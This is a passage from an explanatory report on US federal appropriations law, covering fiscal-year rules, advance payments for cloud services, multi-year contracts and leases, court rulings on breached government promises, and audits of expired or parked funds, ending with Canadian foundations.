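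GAO rejected the board's broader argument because permission to pay early does not let an agency choose which year's appropriation to use. GAO had ruled the same way in 1983, when the National Park Service wanted to pay a year's rent in advance on a lease running from May to April. The service could pay early, but it could not use that fiscal year's money for the months after September.

The start date matters even more for services. On 30 September 2005 the labour board renewed a technical support contract to run from 1 October to the following 30 September, and charged it to the fiscal year ending that day. GAO held that the cost belonged to fiscal 2006. The board then proposed to change the contract so that the work would begin on 30 September, which it said it had always intended. GAO refused to let it rewrite a signed contract to use expired money. Yet the law lets most agencies sign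 a contract of up to 12 months for divisible services, those they can use month by month, if the work begins in one fiscal year and ends in the next. If the original contract had started one day earlier, that law would apparently have let the board use the expiring money for almost a full year of support.

### Cloud software and reserved computing capacity

Cloud suppliers rent out software, or raw processing and storage, from their own data centres. They often charge less to customers who pay upfront or commit for several years, which conflicts with the ban on advance payment. Federal News Network reported in 2023 that agencies were paying 10 to 20 percent more for software subscriptions because of an interpretation of the ban by lawyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts. The figure came from resellers and others in the industry,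 who had an interest in changing that interpretation.

GSA changed its guidance in March 2024. Koses (2024), in *Guidance on Payment for Software Licenses Delivered via SaaS*, told GSA's contracting offices that an upfront payment for online software is not an advance payment if the purchase meets six conditions:

- The agency gets access at the same time as it pays.
- The price is fixed.
- The price covers a set number of users or units for a fixed term.
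- Nothing except that number can change the bill, so the supplier cannot charge by use.
- The supplier demands no other upfront payment in return for access or a discount.
- The service continues without interruption for the whole term.

Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, set no maximum term beyond "a limited period of time". His guidance treats the licence as delivered in full on the first day. In FedScoop's *Congress can make a quick and easy procurement fix to save millions*, Michael Garland, a procurement consultant who wants Congress to change the law, calls this tenuous because a cloud customer pays for continuing use and may face further charges months later. Koses's guidance excludes charges based on use, which weakens Garland's objection. But a customer one day into a yearly subscription has still received only one day of service, and section 3324 limits payment to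 the value of service "already provided".

Koses's guidance covers only software licences, so reserving computing capacity, such as a year's use of a block of processors, would fall outside his conditions even at a flat price. Garland notes that federal purchasing rules allow advances on commercial services where such advances are customary, but only up to 15 percent and with security. He puts the discounts for multi-year commitments at 30 percent or more. Agencies can rarely make such commitments, because the Anti-Deficiency Act prohibits them from committing money that Congress has not appropriated.

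Some agencies buy through a reseller, which commits to the cloud company for three years and resells the capacity to the agency one year at a time. The agency can stop buying after any year, and the reseller bears the loss. The agency may lose part of the discount, since the reseller wants payment for that risk.

The Defense Department has more freedom. Section 1825 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 makes permanent its authority to buy software, hardware, data and services by subscription or according to use, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*. The section also provides that payments under these arrangements do not count as "advance payments" under the department's own contract-financing statute.

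Congress is considering a wider change. On 20 July 2026 the House passed H.R. 4123, which, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), would let agencies pay in advance for certain commercial technology subscriptions, cloud services and other shared computing services. FedScoop's *Bill to modernize federal procurement passes House after stalling last Congress* reported that the bill had no Senate companion. LegiScan's *Federal Improvement in Technology Procurement Act* shows that the bill was referred to a Senate committee on 21 July.

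Take again the civilian agency with $12 million of annual money left on 20 September 2026. Under the present rules, its options for cloud services would probably look like this:

| Purchase | Can 2026 money cover it? | Can the agency pay in full in September? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months of fixed-price software from 30 September | Yes | Yes, through GSA, if it meets the six conditions |
| Twelve months of reserved processors from 30 September | Yes, as a divisible service | No; at most a limited advance |
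| Twelve months of reserved processors from 1 November | No, because the agency could order them in October | No |
| Three years of reserved processors from 30 September | Only with authority for multi-year contracts | No; at most a limited advance |
| Cloud credits for unspecified future use | Doubtful, because the order names no specific service | No |

A reservation that starts on 1 October is harder to classify. If GAO compared it to the labour board's databases, an agency renewing capacity it already used could pay from the old year's funds. If GAO compared it to the board's technical support, the agency would have to use the new year's funds. An agency can avoid the question by starting the service on 30 September.

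If H.R. 4123 became law, the agency could pay for the processors in September. Congress could then no longer rescind the $12 million and would have to rely on whatever refund the contract allowed. But if GAO followed its 2007 reasoning, the agency still could not use 2026 money for capacity it did not need until later.

Emergency planning would not let the agency stockpile processing time as it could masks, because unused hours of capacity are lost. The agency might pay a supplier to keep capacity ready for emergencies, but without multi-year authority that contract would also end within 12 months. The agency would have to buy the machines to keep computing capacity for longer on one year's money.

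## Legal rulings on contracts, leases and staff that bind later budgets

Budget lawyers call a service severable if it can be divided, as processor rental can, and one year's money can generally cover no more than 12 months of it. A three-year study that ends in a single report is non-severable because half of it would be of little use. An agency generally has to record the whole price of such work against the money available when it signs the contract. An agency with expiring money therefore has a reason to describe its needs as one project with one final product.

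The 12-month allowance helps only if the agency commits the money in time. In GAO's *General Services Administration* (2025), GSA had hired instructors for the Air Force from 24 September 2023 to 23 March 2024. Fiscal 2023 money could have paid for the whole order, but the price was about $246,000 more than the Air Force had sent, so GSA capped two parts of the order at the money it had. After the year ended, GSA found that an earlier order had cost about $197,000 less than planned, and a contracting officer wanted to use the savings to cover part of the shortfall. GAO did not allow this because the contractor had agreed to stop work when the capped amount ran out. The government therefore owed nothing more, and adding money would be a new decision that needed current funds. One of the caps also covered what the contractor could claim if the government ended the work early. An agency that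 writes its contracts this way lets a later Congress stop paying without a penalty.

To buy severable services for longer, an agency needs authority for multi-year contracts. Civilian agencies can generally sign contracts for up to five years, a limit GAO restated in its 2026 ruling on the Capitol's emergency supplies. According to GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2016), an agency can record either the full price or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of termination. If Congress does not fund a later year, the agency has to end the contract. It then usually owes a cancellation charge, which repays the supplier for upfront spending it expected to recover over the full term.

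### Stopping a five-year contract after year two

Suppose the agency with $12 million left in September 2026 wants a testing service, and the supplier must first build a $10 million laboratory that costs $2 million a year to run. Ignoring profit and interest, the supplier charges $4 million a year for five years, of which $2 million a year repays the cost of building the laboratory. The agency records $4 million for the first year, plus the $8 million it would still owe for the laboratory if it cancelled after that year. The total is $12 million, so the expiring money is just enough to sign a $20 million contract.

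| If the contract stops after | Paid for service | Cancellation charge | Total cost | Saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $4m | $8m | $12m | $8m |
| Year 2 | $8m | $6m | $14m | $6m |
| Year 3 | $12m | $4m | $16m | $4m |
| Year 4 | $16m | $2m | $18m | $2m |
| Year 5 | $20m | $0 | $20m | $0 |

If Congress refuses to fund the third year, the government owes the supplier $6 million for the part of the laboratory it has not yet paid off, which brings the total cost of two years of testing to $14 million. The remaining three years would have cost another $12 million, so stopping saves only $6 million. A Congress that values those three years at $8 million would not have bought them for $12 million, but it now has a reason to let the contract run.

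Congress does not have to appropriate the $6 million either, because the agency set aside more than that when it signed. The possible charge falls by $2 million a year, which frees some of the money set aside, but that money has expired, so the agency cannot use it for new commitments.

A real charge would also depend on the contract's ceiling and on whether the supplier had other customers for the laboratory. If the supplier needed no special equipment, there might be almost nothing to repay, and Congress could stop the contract cheaply.

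### Rocket parts for a sixth and seventh year

GAO's *Army's Multiple Launch Rocket System Multiyear Contract* (1984) describes how the Army tried to stretch a five-year contract to seven. In December 1982 Congress provided $422.1 million for the rocket system under a multi-year contract. House and Senate negotiators wrote that the contract should last no more than five years and called the Army's two proposed option years "unacceptable" because the Army would start buying materials for them during the first five. Two months later the Under Secretary of the Army told the House appropriations subcommittee on defence that the Army would keep the options anyway.

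In September 1983 the Army signed a contract with Vought Corporation that let it use fiscal 1984 money to buy parts for rockets it would need in 1988, and fiscal 1985 money to buy parts for rockets it would need in 1989. On 30 December 1983 it ordered the parts for the 1988 rockets. The Army wanted them early because they were cheaper in bulk, and would have stored them until it needed them. The lead-time exception did not apply because the parts did not take long to make.

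GAO held that the order was unauthorised. The law on multi-year contracts allowed early bulk purchases only for the years the contract covered, which could not exceed five. The Army replied that the bona fide needs rule had only ever applied to running expenses and consumable goods, not to investments such as missiles. GAO found no support for this. The rule first appeared in the general appropriation act of 1789, and comptrollers had applied it to all kinds of purchases since.

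The Army's better argument was that Congress seemed to have known about the plan. The Army had told four committees about the options and answered questions about them at a hearing, and the 1984 appropriation included the $114.1 million it had requested for advance purchases, which covered the 1988 parts. GAO decided that this was not enough. An exception to the rule had to come from Congress as a whole, in legislation, and members outside those committees could not have learned of the plan from the published reports. One report described the money as paying for parts that take a long time to make, and another referred to the strategy Congress had approved the year before, a five-year contract without options.

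GAO ruled against the Army in December 1984, but by then Vought had supplied the parts for the 1988 rockets and been paid. GAO saw no useful purpose in cancelling the order and trying to recover the money, so the Army kept the parts. GAO recommended only that the Army not place the order for the 1989 parts, due within days, unless Congress authorised it. Congress could still decline to buy the 1988 rockets, but they would now cost less to finish, which would make them harder to refuse.

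### A headquarters lease recorded at $180,000

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, made a much larger commitment than the Army and, unlike the Army, left almost all of it out of its accounts. On 28 July 2010 it leased about 900,000 square feet for ten years at Constitution Center, a newly renovated building in Washington. The SEC put the cost of leasing and occupying the space at $556.8 million, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Improper Actions Relating to the Leasing of Office Space* (2011). A major financial reform law had authorised larger SEC budgets a week before the lease, but Congress had not yet appropriated the money. The inspector general found that staff had overestimated the space they needed by more than 300 percent, and that the agency's growth forecasts supported only about 300,000 square feet.

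GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) reports that the SEC recorded an obligation of $180,000 for a lease under which it estimated it would owe at least $371.7 million. This broke the recording statute, which requires an agency to record the full amount a contract binds it to pay. The bona fide needs rule was not an obstacle, because the SEC's money had no expiry date. The SEC's lawyers had concluded in 1991 that the power to sign long leases included the power to record the rent one year at a time. GAO agreed that the SEC could sign the lease, but held that only explicit words in a statute could excuse it from recording the whole sum.

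SEC (2012) then reported to Congress that it had broken the Anti-Deficiency Act on all 17 current leases it had recorded this way. It still owed $810.2 million on them, equal to 68 percent of its 2011 budget. Setting that much aside at once would have severely disrupted its work, so the SEC proposed that Congress earmark part of each year's appropriation for rent until the leases were paid off. The government was still bound by the leases despite the violation. Because of the violation, Congress had for two decades set the SEC's budget without seeing in the agency's accounts how much of the next budget was already committed to rent.

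Congress did not fund the new staff, and in October 2010, less than three months after signing the lease, the SEC told the landlord it did not need about 600,000 square feet. Two other agencies soon leased about 558,000 square feet, and the SEC later gave up the rest. The landlord demanded $94 million in damages, which the SEC denied owing. Under GSA's *Supplemental Lease Agreement* (2012), GSA took over the remaining space, by then measured at 372,299 square feet, for a firm term of ten years at a total base rent of about $169 million. The agreement preserved the landlord's claims against the SEC. The SEC escaped most of the cost because other agencies needed offices, but the government as a whole still rented the space.

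Other agencies made the same mistake, including the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. It recorded the rent on four long leases in instalments covering as little as a few days. Clauses in the leases were meant to make payment depend on appropriations, but GAO found that the commission had not worded or used them properly. Under a 2009 amendment to its Washington lease, the commission could leave for lack of funds only if Congress gave it no money for leasing. It would then owe the landlord a termination payment from "any available sources".

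An agency can avoid such a commitment by leasing for one year with options to renew. In *Leiter* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a long lease that an agency signed using one-year funds bound the government for only one year, unless officials acted to renew it.

GSA has explicit permission, which the SEC lacked, to lease buildings for up to 20 years and record the rent year by year. Congress has therefore let one agency bind future budgets without showing the full price in any single year. Since 2011 the SEC has used GSA for its new leases. GSA signed a 15-year lease for another SEC headquarters in 2021 but terminated it before the project got past its initial phase, as CoStar's *Federal government cancels deal to build massive agency headquarters in Washington DC* reported.

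### When Congress changes its mind

Congress can end an ordinary purchase contract by ordering the agency to terminate it for convenience. Under the standard fixed-price clause, the contractor is paid the price of finished goods, its costs on unfinished work plus a reasonable profit on them, and the cost of winding up, but no profit on work it never did. In *G. L. Christian* (1963), a federal court held that the right to terminate for convenience applied to an Army housing contract that did not mention it. Contractors on most purchases therefore cannot count on receiving the contract's full value.

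Building leases, insurance policies and promises about regulation often lack such a clause. If the government breaks one, it may owe ordinary damages, which are meant to put the other party where it would have been had the government kept its word. The other party does not have to wait for Congress to vote the money, because the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation created in 1956, pays court judgments against the United States when no other money is available. The agency then has to repay the fund for most purchase contracts, so a lost case can reduce a later budget.

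The Supreme Court set the basic limit in *Lynch v. United States* (1934). The government had sold life insurance to servicemen during the First World War, and beneficiaries sued after Congress repealed the laws behind the policies in 1933 to save money. The court held unanimously that the policies were contracts, which the Constitution protects as property, and that Congress could not cancel them just to cut spending. Congress could withdraw benefits it had given as gifts, which in the court's view included veterans' pensions. The court also accepted that Congress could withdraw the government's consent to be sued, which would leave policyholders with a right they could not enforce, but it found that Congress had not meant to do so in 1933.

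*United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned a promise about regulation. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the government lacked the money to close all the failing institutions it insured. To persuade healthier institutions to take some of them over, regulators let the buyers count an accounting item called goodwill towards their required capital, in some cases for decades. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that later brought the case. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages, but it did not restore the old rules. The lead opinion reasoned that the government had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed, which left Congress free to change them. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions, eventually won about $381 million.

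In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), Native American tribes had contracted to run federal services such as policing and schools, and a statute required the government to cover their overheads in full. From 1994 to 2001, Congress capped total spending on these overheads at a sum that could pay any one tribe but not all of them, so the Bureau of Indian Affairs covered only part of each tribe's overheads. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government owed every tribe the full amount, because a contractor cannot be expected to track how an agency divides a lump sum among others. In 2015 the government agreed to settle the tribes' claims for $940 million.

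The dissenters in *Ramah* thought the decision overrode a clear limit set by Congress. The majority answered that Congress could have limited the cost in other ways, by changing the statute that required full payment or by setting a separate amount for each tribe. The contracts already made payment depend on appropriations, so under the majority's reasoning, a separate cap would have limited what each tribe could claim. Congress can therefore protect later budgets by capping individual contracts, while a cap on the total may only shift the cost to the Judgment Fund.

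A ban on spending can fail in the same way. After Congress promised to share health insurers' losses on new marketplaces, it barred the responsible department from using its main funds to pay the insurers. The Supreme Court held in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) that the government still owed the money, more than $12 billion, because the ban blocked one source of payment without canceling the debt.

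In all these cases, the state could stop doing what it had promised but had to pay for breaking the promise. The rulings protect the other party and give the agency no right to continue the work. If Congress ends a programme and pays what it owes, an official who wanted a long contract to preserve the work has no legal claim. But Congress may be discouraged from ending a programme if it would owe enough money.

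### What the government owes its employees

A permanent federal appointment has no end date, and an employee who has completed probation can usually contest a dismissal, but neither guarantees a salary if funding for the post ends. Courts generally treat federal employment as an appointment under statute, so employees cannot sue for breach of contract when Congress abolishes their jobs. They can still claim pay for work already done. In *United States v. Langston* (1886), a law set a diplomat's salary at $7,500 a year, but Congress later appropriated only $5,000 a year. The Supreme Court awarded him the difference because Congress had never changed the law setting the salary.

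An agency that runs short of money can lay people off, but when deciding whom to keep, it must by law consider each employee's type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. It normally has to give 60 days' written notice. Employees with at least a year of service may receive severance pay of one week's salary for each of their first ten years and two weeks' for each further year, with more for those over 40. The total cannot exceed one year's pay.

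The agency from the earlier example might have hired 100 people at $120,000 each. If it lays them off after two years, their pay during the notice period comes to about $2 million and their severance to about $460,000, ignoring age supplements and unused leave. The total is about a fifth of their $12 million annual payroll, and the agency gets some work from them during the notice period. If the same people had served 20 years, their severance alone would be about $6.9 million. The agency pays these costs from its budget at the time of the layoffs, which Congress may have just cut.

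Pensions last longer, because employees generally earn a right to a federal pension after five years, and a retirement fund pays it without an annual vote, even if Congress has abolished the agency. But a pension does not keep employees at work, so hiring them creates costs for later budgets without preserving the agency's capacity. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, hired with long-term money and later lost many employees.

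AI systems hold no appointments and have no claim to notice, severance or a pension. If an agency used them in place of the 100 employees and Congress ended the work, the agency would still owe their suppliers whatever the contracts provided. For example, the agency might spend the same $12 million a year on a five-year computing contract, with half of each payment covering equipment the supplier had bought at the start and could not reuse. Stopping after year two would then cost $18 million, compared with about $2.4 million for the staff. If the agency instead used a subscription that it renewed every year, it could stop at renewal and owe nothing. Replacing staff with AI could therefore make an agency either easier or harder for Congress to cut, depending on the contract.

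## Audits of money moved into longer-lived government accounts

An agency that has nothing useful to buy or contract for before its money expires can try to move the money into a government account where it stays usable for longer. Until 1990, federal accounting rules kept every agency's old balances available. Defense offices later got a similar result by sending money to other agencies' purchasing funds, and since 2008 a law has allowed the health department to move money into a longer-lived account.

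### How old balances became a reserve

Congress created the M accounts in 1956 to save paperwork, according to GAO's *Expired Appropriations* (1991). Until then, GAO had to certify bills that arrived more than two years after an appropriation expired, and it kept about 35,000 ledgers to do so. GAO, the Treasury and the White House budget office proposed that agencies pay their own old bills from merged accounts. The Defense Department persuaded Congress to go further and let agencies also draw on old unobligated balances, known as merged surplus authority, when a contract cost more than expected. GAO testified that agencies would rarely if ever need to use those balances.

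Merging the balances removed a limit on spending. Suppose a 1980 aircraft contract ran $5 million over its price, and the 1980 appropriation had only $2 million left uncommitted. For the first two years after expiry, charging $5 million to that appropriation would have broken the Anti-Deficiency Act, so the agency would have had to find the other $3 million elsewhere. After the merger, it could have drawn on what remained of every earlier aircraft appropriation.

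The money still could not pay for new commitments. An agency could use it for a contract change only if the change fell within the general scope of the original contract, because such work still met a need of the original year. Contracting officers or the agency's lawyers decided whether a change was within scope, and the decision was often close.

The military services' M accounts grew from $2.7 billion in 1980 to $18.8 billion in 1990, and their merged surplus authority grew from $15.2 billion to $27.1 billion. GAO's summary gives the 1980 surplus as $5.2 billion, but its table and the yearly figures in GAO's *Lapsed Accounts* (1990) show this is a misprint. None of this was cash, so the Treasury would have had to raise the money when the services spent it.

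| Fiscal year | M accounts | Merged surplus authority | Air Force and Navy requests to cover higher contract costs | Value of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $6.7bn | $19.8bn | 72 | $56.9m |
| 1987 | $12.4bn | $22.8bn | 150 | $207.7m |
| 1989 | $18.5bn | $25.4bn | 174 | $559.9m |

Part of the growth had legitimate causes. Defence budgets doubled over the decade, and the services were buying more complex weapons that took longer to build and pay for. Most spending from the M accounts also went on bills agencies already expected. In fiscal 1989, agencies across the government made 1,362 payments of at least $500,000 from these accounts, worth $8.1 billion, according to GAO's *The Government's Use of 'M' and Merged Surplus Accounts* (1990). Agencies restored unobligated authority in amounts above $500,000 only 36 times, for a total of $320 million.

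But the services had also stopped checking whether the old commitments were real. Several officials told GAO that nobody was doing the yearly review that Defense Department rules required, because staff preferred to manage current money, which they could use more freely.

GAO then examined 18 cases in which the services had used old money to cover higher contract costs. It judged nine proper and three improper. In the other six, the services had followed the rules but needed the money because of poor management. GAO picked the cases by judgment, so these proportions are weak evidence about the other requests. Still, the details show how a service could commit itself to more work than its current appropriation would cover.

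In one improper case, the Air Force left acceptance tests out of a contract for four satellites because it did not have enough money that year. It had always intended to buy the tests, and in 1988 it approved about $113 million of expired money for them. GAO held that an agency cannot deliberately leave work out of a contract and later claim the work was within the contract's scope. The Navy got a similar result by delaying. In July 1987 it agreed to pay up to $19 million for extra work on aircraft wings, although it said it had no uncommitted money for the work at the time. It did not settle the price until February 1990, and by then it could use expired money. GAO said the Navy should have recorded the $19 million when it signed the agreement.

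### The B-1B before and after the accounts closed

Many members of Congress first learned about these balances in 1989, from the Air Force's plan to spend about $1.02 billion of expired money on the B-1B bomber's defensive electronics. The electronics were meant to detect and jam enemy radar but had design faults. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989) concluded that the plan was lawful and the changes to the electronics were within the scope of the original contracts. It also found that Congress had less oversight of this money than of current funds that an agency moves between programmes.

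Congress began with a November 1989 law that required the Defense Department to notify it before spending anything on the repair programme. A second law required 30 days' notice before the department restored more than $25 million of old unobligated money for any one programme in a year.

The Air Force soon tested both laws. On 24 January 1990 it notified Congress that it would restore $418 million for the repairs. GAO (1990) recounted in a legal opinion that the existing money was due to run out a week later, and that the contractor, Eaton, was holding back $13.5 million to cover its costs if the work stopped. On 31 January the Air Force told Eaton to continue the work with that reserve and promised to pay up to $13.5 million in termination costs if necessary. It recorded no new obligation, reasoning that it might never have to pay.

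GAO disagreed, because the Air Force now had to either keep funding the contract or pay Eaton to stop. The promise was therefore a new obligation, and the Air Force had made it seven days into the 30-day wait. GAO found that the 24 January letter satisfied the first law but that the Air Force might have broken the second. The work continued anyway, and by August the Air Force had added another $62.3 million in three instalments.

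In November 1990 Congress passed a law that cancelled the merged surplus authority from December, phased out the M accounts by September 1993 and introduced the five-year limit that still applies. The Air Force ended production of the new B-1B equipment on 8 March 1991 for lack of funds, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1991). The Air Force said the law had removed the expired money it had planned to use. It could have asked to move money from other programmes, or asked Congress for more, but chose not to.

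The decision left 13 bombers without defensive electronics, because the Air Force had used their equipment for testing and the modified parts no longer matched the rest of the fleet. Eaton estimated that restarting the contract could cost up to $170 million on top of the $298 million needed to finish it. Other parts of the repair programme went ahead.

The instalments had left much of the programme exposed to the new law. The Air Force had said they would let Congress review the programme before funding it in full. If the Air Force had committed the whole sum in early 1990, the cancellation might not have affected it, because the law still let agencies restore money for obligations they had incurred before December.

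### What survived the 1990 law

The Defense Department restored $1.7 billion under that exception, nearly half of the government-wide total. Its inspector general found that $849 million of this lacked adequate support, according to GAO's *Financial Management* (1993). The largest item was $649 million that the Air Force restored because its headquarters' and bases' records disagreed after 30 years of accumulated errors. The Air Force did not know which set was right, so it accepted the bases' figures and restored enough authority to make the totals match. It could not link the money to any particular contract.

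The department also kept reusing money within the M accounts while they remained open. The 1990 law required it to audit its old commitments by the end of 1991 and cancel those it could not support. By July 1992 it had not finished the audit, but it had taken more than $259 million from old commitments and used it for others. Congress responded in October 1992 by requiring the department, until it completed the audit, to cancel a dollar for every dollar it reused.

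Agencies could still owe money on a contract after cancelling the balance set aside to pay for it. They had cancelled about $4 billion of M account obligations by September 1991, and officials told GAO that many of these covered work the government would still have to pay for. Once the accounts closed, agencies would pay these bills from current appropriations, where the bills would compete with new spending and Congress could see them.

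The 1990 law gave Congress less advance notice than the 1989 law had. Agencies now had to send an annual report on their expired accounts, but the Defense Department had to give notice only of contract changes that required extra work, and no longer of large cost overruns or settlements of contractors' claims. GAO estimated that 56 percent of the increases in its sample would not have required notice under the 1990 law. Congress had evidently come to rely more on limiting expired funds than on being notified of each use.

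### Parking money with another agency

Closing the M accounts did not affect money that an agency appeared to have already spent. Many agencies run revolving funds, which charge other offices for services and use the receipts to pay for more work. If a defence office sends annual money to such a fund in September with an order, it records an obligation, and the money no longer looks unused. If the order is vague, the office can decide months later what to buy, a practice officials call parking.

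GovWorks was a purchasing service in the Interior Department that charged agencies 4 percent of each contract. Congress had set it up as a franchise fund, a kind of revolving fund meant to compete for other agencies' business. The department also ran a purchasing office through a working capital fund, which could recover its costs but not keep a surplus. That fund served other agencies under the Economy Act, a general law on purchases between agencies. The act requires customers to take back any time-limited money that the supplying agency has not earned or committed by the time the money expires. GovWorks had separate legal authority, so customers that had placed a valid order could leave their money with it after the money expired.

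GovWorks had once advertised that it could turn time-limited money into no-year money, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *FY2005 Department of the Interior Purchases* (2007). It had stopped advertising this by the time of the audit, but it still received 44 percent of its fiscal 2005 funds in the last quarter, including about $270 million in September. The inspector general concluded that GovWorks had used expired money for 19 of the 29 defence purchases he reviewed, including three plasma televisions ordered in February 2005 with money that had expired the previous September.

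He also found $577 million of potentially expired money on the department's books in October 2005, about two thirds of it from defence agencies. This is an upper limit on the amount parked, because some of the money was for valid orders. Five of the 12 purchase requests he checked had no established need in the year whose funds were used.

GAO's *Expired Funds and Interagency Agreements between GovWorks and the Department of Defense* (2007) examined four of the contracts, worth about $4.1 million in total. One of them drew on the vague order for equipment from the Pentagon IT Store, which a defence office had sent with $1.8 million in September 2004. After the office chose 160 items, GovWorks bought them in December for $108,196, partly with money from other old orders. Some of that money was from fiscal 2001, and GovWorks later added fiscal 2000 money, which had expired more than four years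 before the purchase.

The Defense Department's order for Xerox printers was specific enough, but GovWorks took too long to act on it. The department sent $40,283 in April 2004, and GovWorks bought no printers until August 2005, almost 17 months later, when it bought 40 Hewlett-Packard models. GAO reasoned that anyone could buy office printers quickly, so a purchase this late could not have met a 2004 need. A specific order therefore keeps expiring money available only if the supplying agency acts on it within a reasonable time.

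GAO had already found in 1984 that the Defense Department's own industrial funds were extending the life of expiring money by starting other offices' orders late. The department's comptroller, its chief financial officer, warned staff against parking funds in 2003 and again in 2005. Purchasing offices earned fees on the money, so they had little reason to refuse it. Interior officials told the inspector general that they relied on the Defense Department to send only valid requests.

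The amounts parked at GSA were larger. Over five years, the Defense Department left between $1 billion and $2 billion in a revolving fund there, according to Government Executive's *Defense inspector general OKs use of GSA contracting offices* (2006). GSA decided in 2005 to clear out money from earlier years, and the department had to return most of it to the Treasury, which was possible because the money was still in the fund.

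The two agencies also disagreed about when the 12-month limit on severable services began. GSA counted from the day it awarded a contract, while the Defense Department counted from the day it sent the money. The department's view left less room for parking money. But awarding a contract can take months, and a GSA official complained that starting the limit at the transfer would push staff into bad purchases. GSA's reading would have avoided that pressure, but it would also have let annual money pay for services well into a second year after the transfer.

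The corrections at GovWorks were mostly to accounts. GAO told the Defense Department to charge all four contracts to fiscal 2005 and to report a violation if that year's money was not enough. It did not suggest returning the equipment. The department stopped paying GovWorks in advance and demanded the return of uncommitted sums above $100,000. Nextgov's *DOD limits GovWorks buys to $100K* (2007) reported that the department also restricted larger purchases through GovWorks. A follow-up audit by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General still found 17 instances of improper use of funds.

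### A fund that makes the transfer legal

In 2008 Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services a way to keep expired money, the Nonrecurring Expenses Fund. The department can move expired balances into the fund before their accounts close, then spend them on buildings and information technology with no deadline. It must notify the appropriations committees before using the money.

If the agency with $12 million left in September 2026 belonged to this department, it could let the money expire and still use it for several years to cover cost increases on its 2026 contracts. If those increases came to $3 million, the department could move the other $9 million into the fund before the account closed in September 2031 and spend it on a data centre in 2035. An agency without such a fund would lose the $9 million.

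The transfer changes what the money can be spent on as well as how long it is available. Congress may have provided the $9 million for salaries, but the agency can now spend it on servers. It cannot spend it on the people who run them, because the fund covers only one-off capital costs. A data centre bought this way would still depend on annual appropriations for staff and power.

The fund should also weaken the motive to rush spending in September, because the department loses less by waiting than an ordinary agency does if it can keep the money. The effect on individual offices is probably smaller, because an office that saves $1 million cannot count on getting it back for its own projects.

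Congress has repeatedly taken money out of the fund, including $1.3879 billion through a rescission in fiscal 2024. A rescission can work well here because uncommitted money sits in a single named account, although the department can keep more of it by signing contracts quickly. Congress can do the same with similar funds at the Departments of Commerce and Veterans Affairs.

### Whether disclosure or legal limits did more

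Auditors had different things to look at in each case:

| Route | What the accounts showed | What auditors had to find out | How Congress or officials regained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| M accounts and merged surplus authority | Large totals for each general purpose | Whether old commitments were valid, and why contract costs had risen | The 1990 law cancelled the surplus and closed the accounts |
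| Parking at GovWorks and GSA | An obligation to another agency | Whether the customer had ordered anything specific, and when the fund bought it | Officials returned unused money and stopped paying GovWorks in advance |
| Nonrecurring Expenses Fund | Uncommitted money in a named fund | Whether each project fits the fund's purpose | Congress receives notice and can rescind uncommitted money |

The B-1B offers the closest comparison between disclosure and a legal limit, because Congress tried both on the same programme within about a year. The Air Force responded to the 1989 notice laws by writing to Congress and continuing to spend, but it ended production after Congress cancelled the old money. This is only one programme, and the Air Force might have found other money if it had wanted the equipment more. But the notice laws had let the Air Force proceed unless Congress passed something to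 stop it. The 1990 law reversed this by making the Air Force ask for money.

Even so, disclosure led to that law. The services' monthly budget reports had shown the growing balances for years, but these were long and did not list the programmes that used the money. Congress acted after a billion-dollar plan for a well-known bomber drew attention to the accounts.

The legal limits at GovWorks were already strict, but they failed for several years because the accounts recorded vague orders the same way as real ones. Auditors could not tell from the accounts alone whether an agency had met the expiry date. Congress had to order a review by the Defense Department's inspector general, according to Nextgov, and auditors had to compare individual orders with what GovWorks later bought. The Defense Department's rules of October 2006 tried to make such checks easier by requiring each order to include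 a specific description of the goods, a statement of work and delivery terms.

For money that stays in an agency's own accounts, the 1990 law now takes effect even if no one notices a particular balance. The Defense Department returned nearly $128 billion of unused money to the Treasury between fiscal years 2009 and 2019, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Pentagon Had $128 Billion In Unused Funds Over 10-Year Stretch*. Under the pre-1990 rules, it could have kept that money indefinitely to cover cost increases on old contracts. Senator Bernie Sanders took older figures of this kind as proof that Congress gives the department more than it can use, but GAO's report did not draw that conclusion (Fortune, 2021).

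## Audits and court rulings on separate funds in Canada, Germany and Japan

A national government can move money further outside the yearly budget than an agency can, because it can create a new fund or outside body and ask the legislature to fill it. Canada paid billions of dollars to independent foundations years before they needed the money. Germany moved unused borrowing authority into a climate fund, and Japan filled multi-year funds from its supplementary budgets. In all three countries the cabinet chose the arrangement, usually with the legislature's approval, so the main question is what a later government or legislature could undo.

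### Nine billion dollars in Canadian foundations

In 1997 Canada's government began paying lump sums to foundations, non-profit corporations with independent boards that give grants for purposes such as research, scholarships and electronic health records. By 31 March 2004 the foundations had received about 9.1 billion Canadian dollars, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Accountability of Foundations* (2005). They had also earned $1.7 billion in interest and spent about $3.2 billion on grants and administration, which left nearly $7.7 billion in their bank accounts and investments. They had signed commitments to pay out only about $2.1 billion of that balance.

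| Foundation | Received | Grants paid | Held on 31 March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Foundation for Innovation (research facilities) | $3,651m | $1,230m | $3,122m |
| Canada Millennium Scholarship Foundation | $2,500m | $1,155m | $1,988m |
| Canada Health Infoway (health records) | $1,200m | $51m | $1,202m |
| Genome Canada | $375m | $188m | $220m |
| Sustainable Development Technology Canada | $350m | $6m | $347m |
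| All foundations, including smaller ones | $9,087m | $2,954m | $7,662m |

The Canadian government gave Canada Health Infoway $500 million in fiscal 2000–01 and another $600 million two years later. Infoway held slightly more than the government had given it in total, because it had earned more in interest than it had spent on grants and running costs.

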